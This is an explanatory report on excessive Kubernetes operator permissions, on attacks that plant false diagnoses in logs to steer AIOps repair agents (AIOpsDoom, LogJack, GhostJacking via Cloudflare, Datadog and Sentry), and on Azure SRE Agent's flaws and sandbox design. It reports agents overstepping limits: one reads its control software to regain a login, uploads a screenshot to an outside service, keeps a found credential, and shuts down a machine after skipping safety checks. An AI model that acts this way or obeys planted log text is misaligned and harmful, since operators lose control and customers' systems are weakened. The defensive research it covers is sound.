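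The same team tested components that customers can switch on when they create a cluster with Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Alibaba. It found excessive permissions in 17 of 47, including nine of Alibaba's 13. One was a Prometheus monitoring component that ran on every node of an Alibaba cluster and could read every secret, so an attacker who took over any node could read them all. An earlier review by Prisma Cloud, a cloud security business, found privileged credentials on every node in 62.5% of the Kubernetes platforms it examined, though that percentage could have come from a sample as small as eight.

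Gu and colleagues counted more kinds of harm, including damage to other pods and access to their data, which may explain their higher figure. Their tool analyses the code in each pod to find which permissions it uses, then compares these with the permissions in the configuration file. It found 106 pods across the 50 applications with excessive permissions that an attacker could exploit. Its precision was 94.6%, so about one report in twenty was a false alarm. Precision doesn't measure how many problems the tool missed.

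Chen and colleagues looked for operators that a user could direct at objects outside the user's own namespace. Their software traced text in custom resources to see whether it could determine which namespace an operator acted on or affect a cluster-wide object. Secrets were the most common target, in 102 operators. In 33, a user's request could lead the operator to create a ClusterRoleBinding.

For example, Google's El Carro operator for Oracle databases let users restore a backup from another namespace, which would give them another customer's data. An operator for Grafana Tempo, which stores request traces, could give an attacker permissions across the whole cluster. Developers have confirmed eight of the flaws. The 14% figure comes from automated analysis of operators found through a GitHub search. Presumably hardly anyone runs many of these operators, so the figure is a poor guide to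 the share of real clusters at risk.

### Are broad permissions harmless until someone compromises the operator?

A vendor might argue that an operator uses its permissions only as its programmers intended, and that the unused ones do no damage unless somebody breaks in. The severity scores partly account for this. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18608* rates the pipelines flaw 8.7 on the assumption that the attacker already has high privileges. CISA's assessment in the register entry recorded no exploitation as of 11 August 2026.

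The pipelines operator is the best counterexample, because a second flaw showed how an ordinary user could gain its permissions. TridentStack's catalogue entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-18617*, describes a setting that lets users add options to the operator's database connection. Someone with permission to edit a single namespace could choose options that exposed files from the operator's pod, including its service account token, and then use the token to control the cluster. Red Hat called the operator's excessive permissions the flaw's "blast radius amplifier" and has since resolved the flaw.

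Broad permissions don't change an attacker's chance of stealing the token, but they make the next step in the attack chain almost certain to succeed. Real attackers do steal secrets from clusters, as an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed in July 2026.

The argument fails completely for the flaws that Chen and colleagues studied and for the two at Instana. In these cases the operator handles the request as programmed, and the attacker never breaks into it. This is the confused deputy problem again. A user names a secret in somebody else's namespace, as Tymshare's customer named the billing file, and the operator reads it with its own permissions.

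Least privilege is not much help here. Chen and colleagues point out that the operators would stop working without the permissions in question. Their solution is to check each custom resource before it reaches the operator. A small program looks up whether the user already has access to the objects the request mentions, and rejects the request if not.

In tests on six vulnerable operators, the check blocked every malicious request and added about 4 milliseconds to a request that otherwise took 98. It needs only a few dozen lines of code, but the programmer has to know which parts of a request refer to other objects, so each operator needs its own version.

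Operators that use language models may further weaken the vendor's argument. Yakim (2026), in *OperTraitors*, expects them to turn passive mistakes in permissions into active threats. This seems plausible because conventional code uses a permission only when a programmer wrote an instruction that needs it, while a language model with general-purpose tools might use other permissions if planted text prompted it to.

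### From documented function to a narrower role

Yakim works for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and reported the Turbonomic flaw to IBM. He found it with OperTraitor, an open-source tool that Unit 42 released in September 2026. OperTraitor reads the permissions of operators installed in a cluster or listed on OperatorHub, a public catalogue. A language model then compares those permissions with what each operator's documentation describes, and the tool turns the difference into a risk score. Yakim also found abandoned operators with overly broad permissions still listed in the catalogue.

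Prometurbo's documented job is to fetch measurements from Prometheus and send them to Turbonomic. It may need a password for each of those systems, but the job doesn't require access to every secret in the cluster. A reviewer can spot this mismatch by comparing the tool's permissions with its documented job, without reading any code.

Documentation can be vague or out of date, however, and a language model can misread it, so such a score is better for deciding what to review first than for deciding what to remove. EPScan's comparison with program code is more exact, though it requires access to the code. A third option is to look at an account's past activity. Palo Alto Networks' *Turning Kubernetes Last Access to Kubernetes Least Access Using KIEMPossible* (2025) introduces a tool that cuts permissions down to those in use. This is risky because a function needed only in emergencies, such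 as restoring a backup, may not appear in months of records.

Once a reviewer has found the excess, there are several ways to remove it. The developers who responded to Yang and colleagues used different ones:

- KubeVirt restricted its operator to secrets with particular names.
- Kubewarden, which enforces security policies, replaced access to all secrets with access to those in its own namespace.
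- OpenFeature, which switches software features on and off, kept the right to change one ClusterRoleBinding and gave up the right to change the others.
- Clusternet, which manages several clusters at once, had given one component every permission on every object. It deleted that role.

Each component of a product can also have its own service account, so that the component running on every node doesn't have the permissions of the most powerful one. These measures take work, because software may crash if it loses a permission it needs, and vendors can't always know in advance which namespaces their products will have to serve.

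Even a carefully narrowed role can be powerful. Red Hat advises administrators to limit the pipelines operator to a short list of objects, but the list still includes secrets and deployments. Because a deployment creates pods, an account that can create deployments in every namespace can run a pod under any service account in the cluster. If the operator keeps these rights throughout the cluster, as Red Hat's wording implies, its token would be valuable to an attacker. Limiting individual actions or using a separate RoleBinding for each namespace that has pipelines could reduce the danger.

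Reviewers who check permissions one at a time can easily miss such indirect routes. Giordano (2026), in *Why your RBAC linter misses privilege escalation chains*, notes that kube-linter, a common checking tool, catches direct grants of cluster-admin and excessive access to secrets but misses chains of weaker permissions. He presents kube-chainsaw, a tool that searches for these chains, much as Heat-ray searched for paths between Windows accounts.

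Where a product does need broad access, encryption can still protect the secrets. *KubeKeeper* (2025) describes a system that encrypts them automatically and lets only explicitly authorised pods see the decrypted contents. In tests on 498 applications, the system protected secrets against all the excessive permissions the researchers had identified, without changes to the applications' code. A monitoring agent with permission to list every secret would receive mostly unreadable text.

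## False log entries that mislead AI repair agents

Unlike a Kubernetes operator, which acts on requests from people with some access to the cluster, an AIOps agent acts on telemetry. Strangers can write parts of that telemetry because applications log what their visitors send them. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested how an attacker could exploit this in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. In their trials, an outsider with no special access got AIOps agents to choose a harmful repair about 90% of the time.

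### From alert to proposed repair

An AIOps agent usually starts work when a monitoring rule raises an alert, such as when too many requests fail within a minute. Some agents respond to tickets or chat messages instead, and others inspect the system on a fixed schedule. After several rounds of queries, the agent submits a cause and a repair. An engineer may carry out the repair, or the agent may pass it to a second agent that can run commands on the machines. In an interview, The CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini said that one of his main reasons for studying these agents was that they have administrator-level privileges.

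The attacker in the paper uses only the public side of an application, such as a shop's website, and doesn't know which agent or model the shop runs. The attacker gets text into the logs by triggering errors. Applications record failed operations together with the input that caused them, because engineers need these details to investigate. An entry about a failed login may include the username, and an entry about a missing page usually includes the requested address and the text that identifies the browser, all of which the visitor controls.

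AIOpsDoom, the researchers' attack tool, first explores the application's public interface to find every place that accepts input. It then sends requests that are likely to fail, with the attacker's text in the fields it can change. It has to try many fields because an outsider can't see which ones the application logs. On a demonstration social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries containing the text. The burst of failures can also set off the alert that starts the agent, which gives the attacker some control over when the agent investigates as well as what it reads.

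In the graph of identities, any member of the public now has a data link to the agent, and the agent can change the live machines. The link is unintended. It exists because logging visitors' input is good engineering practice and the agent cannot reliably tell the application's words in a log entry from a visitor's. The agent becomes a confused deputy, and its repair leaves a weakness that the attacker can exploit directly.

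### Why a false diagnosis works where an order fails

The planted text describes a plausible cause for the errors and a repair that would fix it. The agent is already looking for both, so the text can mislead it without telling it to abandon its task or ignore its rules.

Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds an easy way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, whereas in the attack on AIOps agents, the attacker supplies that shortcut. Their example of ordinary reward hacking is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for each bit of dust it collects, so it drops the dust and collects it again.

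An overt instruction conflicts with the agent's task, and developers have trained their models to resist such instructions. The researchers tried ten ordinary prompt injections from public sources, three times each, on the combination of application, agent and model most vulnerable to their own attack, and all of them failed. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs, often proposing countermeasures, ignored it in 42.9%, and ran out of steps in the rest.

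One successful run shows that the false diagnosis can work even when it fits the evidence poorly. The agent first checked network errors and memory use, then found the planted text in the web server's logs at its fifth step. The text was in the middle of an error message, where repair advice would not normally appear. The agent accepted it anyway and added the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not mentioned. Agents often added true details like this, which made the false diagnosis more convincing.

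Prompt injection detectors were little help. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every planted entry, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean telemetry. Their developers built them to find text that tries to take control of a model, and advice to change a software version looks like routine maintenance.

Other experiments suggest that the weakness isn't specific to logs. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), researchers put one plausible false article at the top of an agent's search results. Accuracy collapsed in all the frontier models tested, even though the agents could also read truthful sources. The agents used their tools about as much as before and remained confident. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), data-analysis agents solved 92% to 99% of tasks when their tools worked correctly, but only 59% to 67% when some tools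 returned corrupted results.

### The 180 trials

The researchers ran their trials on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft test bed that runs realistic applications and gives agents tools to diagnose them. AIOpsLab normally injects faults for the agents to find, but in these trials the applications were healthy and the only problems came from the attacker's failed requests. More than 100 failed requests within 60 seconds triggered an alert.

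There were three applications: SocialNet, a social network; AstronomyShop, an online shop; and HotelReservation, a booking system. The researchers attacked two kinds of agent on each. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Flash adds supervision of the workflow and lessons from past failures. Each agent ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted one of three repairs:

- adding a malicious source of software packages, which would let the attacker install any program;
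- downgrading a service to a version with known security flaws;
- changing a setting in a way that weakens security.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. The researchers ran each one five times on fresh virtual machines, for 180 trials.

| Grouped by | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet 97%, AstronomyShop 92%, HotelReservation 82% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
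| Agent | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade 93%, package source 88%, weaker setting 88% |
| All trials | 90% |

HotelReservation was the hardest target because its way of recording errors let outsiders plant text only in its traces. These store request URLs, and URL encoding garbled the text. On AstronomyShop, the difficulty was getting the agent to see the planted text. Planted entries equaled only 5.5% of the number of requests, against 75% on SocialNet, and the application produced a lot of other telemetry that the attacker couldn't influence. The attack still succeeded 92% of the time, so a few readable entries seem to be enough.

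GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at detecting entries that looked broken. But even Flash with GPT-4.1, the most resistant pairing, chose the attacker's repair in 82% of trials. The researchers also ran this pairing on a schedule, without an alert, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

A trial counted as a success if the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted. Agents word their repairs differently, so the researchers had another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, compare the two. To reduce bias, they chose a model that was not running any of the agents. They checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. Twenty checks can't rule out a modest error rate, since a model that was wrong 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. The true rate is probably much lower, though, because the comparison is easy.

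The published figures differ slightly, but not enough to matter. The paper's breakdown of failures counts 20 failed runs, 13 of them on HotelReservation, which would make the success rate 89% overall and 78% for that application. Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, give an overall average of 89.2%. More importantly, the 90% figure counts harmful repairs that an agent recommended or carried out. An attacker would still need the repair to go ahead and would then have to exploit the weakness before somebody noticed it.

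### AIOpsShield

The same researchers built a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes text written by strangers from telemetry before the agent reads it. The first three of its four steps take place before the agent is deployed.

1. **Mark the input.** The defender runs AIOpsDoom's exploration and request tools on the defender's own application, but with a harmless and unique marker in place of the false diagnosis.
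2. **Find where it surfaces.** AIOpsShield collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including slightly altered or encoded copies. Any field that contains the marker is one that an outsider can write.
3. **Derive templates.** A language model writes a pattern that splits each affected type of log entry into labelled fields, such as the time, the error code and the username. AIOpsShield tests the pattern on copies of the entry with random text in place of the marker, and has the model try again if the pattern fails. Telemetry with a strict structure doesn't need a model for this, because ordinary code can work out the fields.
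4. **Replace untrusted fields.** When the agent requests telemetry, AIOpsShield matches each entry against the templates and swaps the outsider's text for a neutral label, such as "User#12".

The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can see that one user caused forty errors without reading what the user wrote. Engineers can still read the original entries.

The setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 132 for AstronomyShop and 12 for HotelReservation. The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded. They also tested whether the defence makes agents worse at diagnosis and repair by giving Flash with GPT-4.1 twelve such tasks, three times each. It completed 18 of the 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it.

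That loss is small, but the test wasn't very sensitive. The agent failed five of the twelve tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks couldn't reveal any harm. The twelve tasks also involve only two underlying faults, a wrong port number and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. Some real faults do, such as a crash caused by an unusual character in a name. In such a case, AIOpsShield would hide the decisive clue from the agent, and an engineer would have to find it in the original log.

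### How far the protection reaches

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a later paper, cites the result with little qualification, reporting that cleaning the telemetry blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. That is accurate for the attacks in the rerun, but the researchers had designed AIOpsShield to stop those attacks.

The first concern is coverage, because the attack and the defence use the same exploration tool. Any input the tool overlooks is missing from both the templates and the test. The zero therefore shows that replacement works for the fields the tool can find, but not how many it misses. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that coverage depends on the exploration, and they advise defenders to add inputs they know from the source code and to check the templates by hand.

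They also argue that a defender, who can read the code, will usually know more about it than an attacker. This is a good argument at the time of setup, but a new version of the application may log something that no template covers, so the defender would have to repeat the setup with every release.

The rerun also didn't include an adaptive attacker, one who knows about AIOpsShield and designs the attack around it. The researchers accept that such an attacker could find text that a pattern fails to match, or log entries with too little structure to fit any template. An attacker could also influence the agent through the number or timing of failed requests, which AIOpsShield doesn't hide. This method is much weaker, because many errors can make a healthy service look faulty but can't direct the agent to a particular repair.

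Text can also reach the agent by routes that a crawl of the application would not find. SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reported that the security company Tenet demonstrated several of them at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026. Two involved the monitoring services Datadog and Sentry. Many websites carry a token or address that lets outside software send error reports to one of these services, and Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog tokens and nearly 2,400 exposed Sentry addresses. Anyone who has one can write a complete false entry without touching the application. A template helps little there, because no part of the entry is trustworthy. In the Sentry case, the service's own AI agent repeated the entry's false advice as its own finding, and a second agent then trusted it.

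Tenet's third route went through Cloudflare's firewall, which blocked the attacker's suspicious web request but logged it, including the planted text. An agent then read the log. It was also allowed to change the website's address records, and its "repair" redirected web and email traffic to the attacker. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a similar and possibly vulnerable setup.

Attackers can also plant false entries through cloud storage, because its logs include file names and search terms that users choose. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) warns that decoys, fake resources that defenders set up to attract intruders, increase this risk. An intruder who can write to a decoy can expect the defender's agent to read the result.

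### Do newer models resist?

The GPT-4o version in the trials dates from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so both are old. No one seems to have published a rerun of AIOpsDoom on 2026 models, but similar experiments give some idea of what to expect.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, using 32 malicious texts planted in cloud logs and similar records, along with ten harmless records. Each model received every malicious text and harmless record five times. The models had tools for running commands, but the test software intercepted the commands. The table shows five of the eight models.

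| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran any dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The two Claude models, the newest in the table, did far better than the others, but Sonnet 4.6's score of zero slightly overstates its resistance. Although it never ran a planted command word for word, it ran some other dangerous command in about a fifth of the attack trials and in none of the harmless ones, so the planted text had an effect. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on malicious ones. It may be too ready to make changes in general, which would worry an operator even without an attacker.

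Shah's results support the explanation of why false diagnoses work. Texts that openly claimed to override the model's instructions tended to fail, while texts that imitated a company's own repair procedures succeeded. In five trials of each, GPT-4o always resisted one text of the first kind and always obeyed one of the second. Microsoft's detector caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. Telling the models to report their findings and make no repairs worked much better. Every model except Llama then ran the planted commands in 2% of trials or fewer, while Llama still ran them in 30%.

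Tenet got a very different result for Sonnet 4.6. Its Cloudflare attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running that model. SC Media doesn't give the number of trials, and SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* notes that Tenet is a startup that protects organisations from rogue agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap between 0% and 90% is too large to put down to chance. The planted text, the tools and the software around the model all differed, and any of these could matter. A model's score on one set of attacks is evidently a poor predictor of how it will handle a different set.

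The security company Eye Security found a milder case in the AI agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw reads its own logs when troubleshooting, and it had stored text from outside requests in them unchanged. In the company's test, OpenClaw's safeguards detected the planted text, and the testers could not get the agent to run commands.

Better test beds are appearing. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 incidents in real open-source applications on Kubernetes, where agents take 68 steps on average, while AIOpsDoom's trials stopped at 35. However, *Incident-Arena* measures how well agents repair faults, not how well they resist deception. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) calls a benchmark for prompt injection on Kubernetes the most important next step.

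### Checking whether the signals agree

Bilal and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Software summarises the metrics, traces and logs separately, as m, t and l, and computes a measure of how much they disagree, d(m, t, l). The evidence passes if

d(m, t, l) ≤ δ,

where the operators set the threshold δ using clean data. If it fails, the agent must seek more confirmation or work with less autonomy. This could expose a compromised machine that logs normal operation while traces from neighbouring services show its replies timing out.

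Bilal and colleagues point out that signals can agree and still all be wrong. Comparing signals is also less effective against AIOpsDoom because the errors it causes are real. The attacker sends a hundred failing requests, which appear in the metrics and logs and may appear in the traces. Only the explanation for the errors is false, and agreement about the symptoms doesn't test that explanation.

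Testing what the diagnosis predicts would be more useful. If an agent blames an incompatible database, ordinary customers' orders should also be failing. If the only failures are requests for pages that never existed, the diagnosis is probably wrong. Each diagnosis needs a different check, so this is harder to automate than a single threshold.

### Would an engineer notice?

Pasquini recommends that a human confirm any high-stakes action. But he and his colleagues designed the false repairs to look normal to a human too, and the most successful one, the downgrade, is something engineers do routinely. Their trials included no human reviewers, so nobody knows how many of the repairs an engineer would have stopped. Bilal and colleagues list fatigue, time pressure and misplaced trust among the reasons human approval fails. They found no long-term study of engineers working with an AIOps agent.

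Approval should probably work better if the request includes the log entries behind the agent's diagnosis. The agent's report is a tidy diagnosis with the correct server version, but the original log entry has repair advice where a username should be, which most engineers would find odd. Some repairs are also suspicious whatever the diagnosis. A fixed rule against unknown package sources would have blocked one of the three harmful repairs without anyone having to judge the evidence.

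Planted text can also claim that someone has already approved a change. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested network-management agents with tickets, logs and chat messages containing fake approvals, fake emergencies or simple malicious orders. Three small, older open models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack trials. Different warnings in the models' instructions cut this to between 18% and 26%, and using a second model as a judge cut it to 10%.

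The most effective defence was a program that ignored the text and looked up the approval in a separate record, which named the device, the exact change and the permitted time. It blocked all 240 attacks and allowed all of the properly approved changes. This result assumes that the attacker can't alter the approval record. The program also checks only that an approval exists, so it would not stop a harmful repair that an engineer had approved because of the false diagnosis.

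## Azure SRE Agent: its flaws of 2026 and its security design

Azure SRE Agent is an AIOps agent that Microsoft sells to investigate and repair faults in customers' live systems on Azure, its cloud. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large services running. In 2026, Microsoft disclosed two serious flaws in the agent. The company has also published an account of the agent's mistakes and of the design it built in response, which keeps the agent's credentials where the agent can't read them. This closes one important route for an attacker, but other secrets can still reach the agent in the output of its commands, and users can lend it rights that its own account lacks.

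### What the agent can reach and change

Microsoft was already running more than 1,300 instances of the agent on its own services when it left preview in March 2026. The agent uses a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. It reads Azure's logs and metrics, and customers can also connect it to code repositories and ticketing systems. According to Microsoft's *Bringing AI-Powered SRE to Your On-Premise Server Estate For Unifying Ops* (2026), they can connect it to servers in their own data centres too. The agent makes repairs through Azure's command-line tool. Microsoft sets no general limit on these repairs, so the agent can run any command an engineer could run there, provided it has permission.

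The agent's permissions belong to a managed identity, a service account whose credentials Azure manages. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels, Reader and Privileged. Reader only lets the agent view resources, while Privileged also lets it change them. The customer chooses the level and the resource groups it covers when creating the agent.

A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent needs approval before it acts. In Review mode, it proposes an action and waits for an answer, while in Autonomous mode it acts at once and reports afterwards. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review for production systems. Users also have roles. Standard Users can chat with the agent and request actions, but only Administrators can approve them.

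An agent can also have sub-agents. The blogger msandbu (2026) notes in *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* that these share the main agent's identity, although each can run in either mode. A sub-agent that acts on its own therefore has the same permissions as one whose changes an engineer reviews.

The agent's settings don't cleanly separate reading from writing. In a post about cost reports, Microsoft explains that the agent has to use its tool for write commands to look up spending, because Azure's billing system expects the type of web request normally used to submit data. A customer who wants these reports has to enable the write tool and rely on the identity's permissions to prevent changes.

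### CVE-2026-32173: outsiders could watch the agent work

Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at the security company Enclave AI, found that outsiders could watch other organisations' agents at work. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) dates the disclosure to 2 April 2026 and rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10.

The agent streamed its activity through a central hub. To connect, a program needed a sign-in token from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Each organisation has its own Entra ID directory of accounts, called a tenant. According to Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026), the hub accepted tokens from any tenant. It checked that the token was valid and intended for this service, but not whether the holder belonged to the customer's organisation or had any role on the agent.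 It then sent every event to everyone connected.

An eavesdropper needed only the agent's predictable web address and about 15 lines of code. The stream contained users' prompts, the agent's answers and reasoning, and every command with its full output. Microsoft classed the flaw as improper authentication, a failure to establish who the caller is. But the missing step looks more like authorisation, since the hub received a valid token but didn't check what its holder was allowed to see.

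Reading was all the flaw permitted, and the severity rating records no loss of integrity or availability. Reading can still supply the next link of an attack chain:

1. An outsider connects to the agent's stream with an account from an unrelated organisation.
2. The agent runs a routine task, and the output includes a web application's deployment credentials.
3. The outsider uses those credentials to install an altered version of the application.
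4. The altered application runs under the original's service account and can read whatever databases or secrets that account can.

Tsarimi demonstrated the first two steps in Enclave's test environment, where the agent returned deployment credentials for live web applications. The other two are hypothetical and depend on how the victim's systems are set up. They need no further flaw, though, because the outsider now has credentials, a link in the attack that the severity rating leaves out.

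Even a stream without passwords would be useful to an attacker. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher at the Swiss financial infrastructure company SIX Group, told Network World that intruders usually have to work hard to understand a network, whereas an SRE agent may already have assembled that knowledge. He compared the flaw to "watching a privileged operator think out loud". An eavesdropper could also learn which log entries the agent reads and relies on, which would make it easier to plant false ones.

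Microsoft fixed the hub on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Enclave advised customers who had used the preview to review any credentials that might have passed through the agent. Enclave's advice is safer, because fixing the hub doesn't invalidate a password that someone has already copied. CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 3 April, but this is weak reassurance, because an eavesdropper would have left no trace that the victim could find.

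### CVE-2026-62830: a more serious flaw with few details

On 6 August 2026, Microsoft disclosed a second flaw, with a severity of 9.9. According to Microsoft's one-sentence description, missing authorisation let an authorised attacker "elevate privileges over a network". Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces this description, and *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, has the same wording.

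According to the codes behind the score, the attacker needed an account with low privileges but no help from another user. The damage could spread beyond the agent to other systems, with high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Microsoft marked the flaw as confirmed and officially fixed, with no proven exploit at that time.

Microsoft has not explained which check was missing. The description could fit a Standard User performing actions reserved for Administrators, or one customer's user giving orders to another customer's agent. In the first case, customers would need to review only their own staff's activity, but in the second they would have to consider attackers from anywhere. The April flaw let outsiders read data, while this one could also have let an attacker make changes.

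### Four mistakes without an attacker

In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment.*, Microsoft describes four incidents that led it to redesign the agent:

- During a test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of the software that controlled it, worked out the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to disk for later use.
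- The agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for images. It found a free text-recognition service on the internet and uploaded the picture, which was fortunately a test image.
- While investigating a fault, the agent found a credential in a customer's code repository. It repeated the credential in its report and stored a copy in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third. The agent remembered a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway.

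The reminder did nothing about the extra copies. Staff replacing a leaked password know to look in the code repository, but hardly anyone would think to look in an agent's memory. In the shutdown case, the agent had every permission it needed, so stricter access control would have helped only by preventing it from doing the job at all.

Microsoft concluded that neither a prompt nor a control within the agent's reach can guarantee its behavior. It decided to assume that the agent will eventually do anything its environment allows, whether because of a planted log entry or its own error, and to put the controls where the agent can't reach them.

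### Keeping credentials outside the agent

At first, commands and code written by the model ran on the same machine as the agent's control software and credentials, so the agent could read the GitHub login procedure. The new design separates these parts.

The model's reasoning and the control software stay in a trusted environment. Commands and model-written code run in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that only one agent uses. Microsoft chose virtual machines over containers, a lighter way of isolating programs, because containers on one machine share the core of its operating system. A separate identity service manages the credentials. A proxy server checks each outgoing request from the sandbox before forwarding it.

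Suppose the agent wants to save a code change to a repository on GitHub. As Microsoft describes the process, it works roughly like this:

1. Git, the standard program for managing code, asks for a credential in the usual way.
2. It receives a handle, a string that is useless outside the proxy.
3. Git sends its request with the handle attached, and the proxy intercepts it.
4. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to this tool call, this repository and this operation, and that nothing has used it before.
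5. The proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request.

A program that copies the handle gains nothing. The agent also can't reveal its GitHub login, because the system now issues and renews credentials outside the sandbox. This design applies least privilege to a single action, which is much narrower than a role an administrator assigns once and leaves in place for years.

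In the graph of identities, the design removes the credential links from the sandbox to other systems but leaves the command links. An attacker who misleads the agent doesn't need its credentials, because the proxy attaches them to any request that passes the checks. But the attacker loses access when they lose control of the agent, whereas someone who steals an ordinary token can use it from another machine until it expires.

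Microsoft's published descriptions do not fully agree on how tools get credentials. In its technical documentation, Microsoft first says the identity service gives a short-lived token to the tool's process, then says the tool's code never handles tokens. It also mentions a setup for private networks in which the sandbox can get credentials from an attached storage volume. The difference matters because malicious code in the sandbox could copy a real token, even a short-lived one, but could do nothing with a handle.

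The descriptions also differ on what persists between commands. The technical documentation states that each tool call runs in a fresh process and cannot see another call's environment. Microsoft's *Security Overview* states that files and environment persist between calls within a conversation. If the *Security Overview* is right, a secret that one command writes to a file remains available to later commands in the same conversation.

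### Is credential theft "structurally impossible"?

Microsoft names three properties that, it claims, make credential theft "structurally impossible". A separate service manages the credentials, each token works for one tool call, and a tool's process receives only the environment variables that someone has explicitly declared for it. (Programs often keep passwords in environment variables, which are named settings that a process can pass on to the processes it starts.)

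The claim is plausible for the credentials the agent uses to log in, but it does not hold for credentials the agent encounters in data. An Azure command can return a storage key or database password as its normal result, and a log or configuration file can contain one. Microsoft acknowledges this in its account of the redesign and gives the memorised secret as an example. The deployment credentials in Enclave's test also appeared in command output, so per-call tokens would not have kept them out of the eavesdropper's stream.

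Microsoft's remedy is to scan tool output and remove secrets before the model sees them. It was still testing this filter internally when it published the account. A filter can only remove secrets it recognises. Many cloud keys have a distinctive format, but a password someone typed into a configuration file can look like any other word.

A secret that gets through can remain stored for a long time. According to the technical documentation, the agent never writes raw query results to permanent storage. The *Security Overview* states, however, that the stored conversation may include excerpts from those results, and that Microsoft keeps the conversation until somebody deletes it. Anyone who gains access to old conversations could therefore find secrets from investigations that ended months ago. Memory files also persist across conversations.

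Some connections to outside services also depend on long-lived credentials. To connect the agent to Atlassian's ticketing and documentation products, Microsoft recommends a personal API token, which remains valid until someone revokes it. Microsoft's instructions link to a page that preselects every available permission, although the user can choose fewer. The full set includes permission to administer code repositories and change deployment pipelines in Bitbucket, Atlassian's code hosting service, even though Atlassian didn't yet list any Bitbucket tools as supported. A leaked token could therefore give an attacker access to a deployment pipeline through permissions the agent had no use for.

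### Where the agent can send data

A proxy that restricts destinations can stop an agent from uploading a customer's screenshot to an unknown website. Microsoft describes its proxy as blocking all traffic that no rule permits, but the default network mode in its *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* is "Unrestricted", which lets the agent reach any address on the internet.

| Network mode | Where the agent can send traffic | Recommended use |
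|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted (default) | Anywhere on the internet | Development and testing |
| Limited | Addresses on an approved list | Blocking particular destinations |
| Full VNet | Wherever the customer's own network and firewalls allow | Production systems in large organisations |

The two descriptions might apply to different kinds of traffic or different versions of the product. But a customer who has read only about the blocking proxy could easily leave the default in place, which lacks the control that would probably have stopped the Orion chain. The screenshot upload might then succeed again. An attacker can use an open connection to get stolen data out and also to get instructions in, since the agent may read a web page that contains planted text.

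Even with Full VNet, traffic to connected services still goes over the public internet during the preview. Administrators can also let code repositories and package downloads bypass the private network. Microsoft regards this option as a temporary aid for customers whose firewalls can't filter by hostname.

### Borrowing a user's rights

The agent first tries an action with its own managed identity. If that identity lacks permission, the agent can request a user's rights instead, which Microsoft calls the on-behalf-of fallback. The user sees a description of the action and a button to approve it. After approval, the action runs with the user's credentials.

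This is better than giving the agent broad rights permanently. A customer can choose the Reader level and grant more for one repair at a time, after a person has looked at it. But the Reader level then limits only what the agent can do alone. Let A be the set of actions that the agent's identity permits, and U₁ to Uₙ the sets that its approvers' accounts permit. With the fallback, the agent can potentially perform any action in

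A ∪ U₁ ∪ … ∪ Uₙ,

so long as the right person agrees. Only Administrators may approve, and Microsoft suggests giving that role to cloud administrators and incident commanders, who tend to have extensive rights. A false log entry can't make a Reader-level agent change a firewall directly, but it can lead the agent to propose the change to someone whose account allows it. An auditor who checks only the agent's own role would miss this path.

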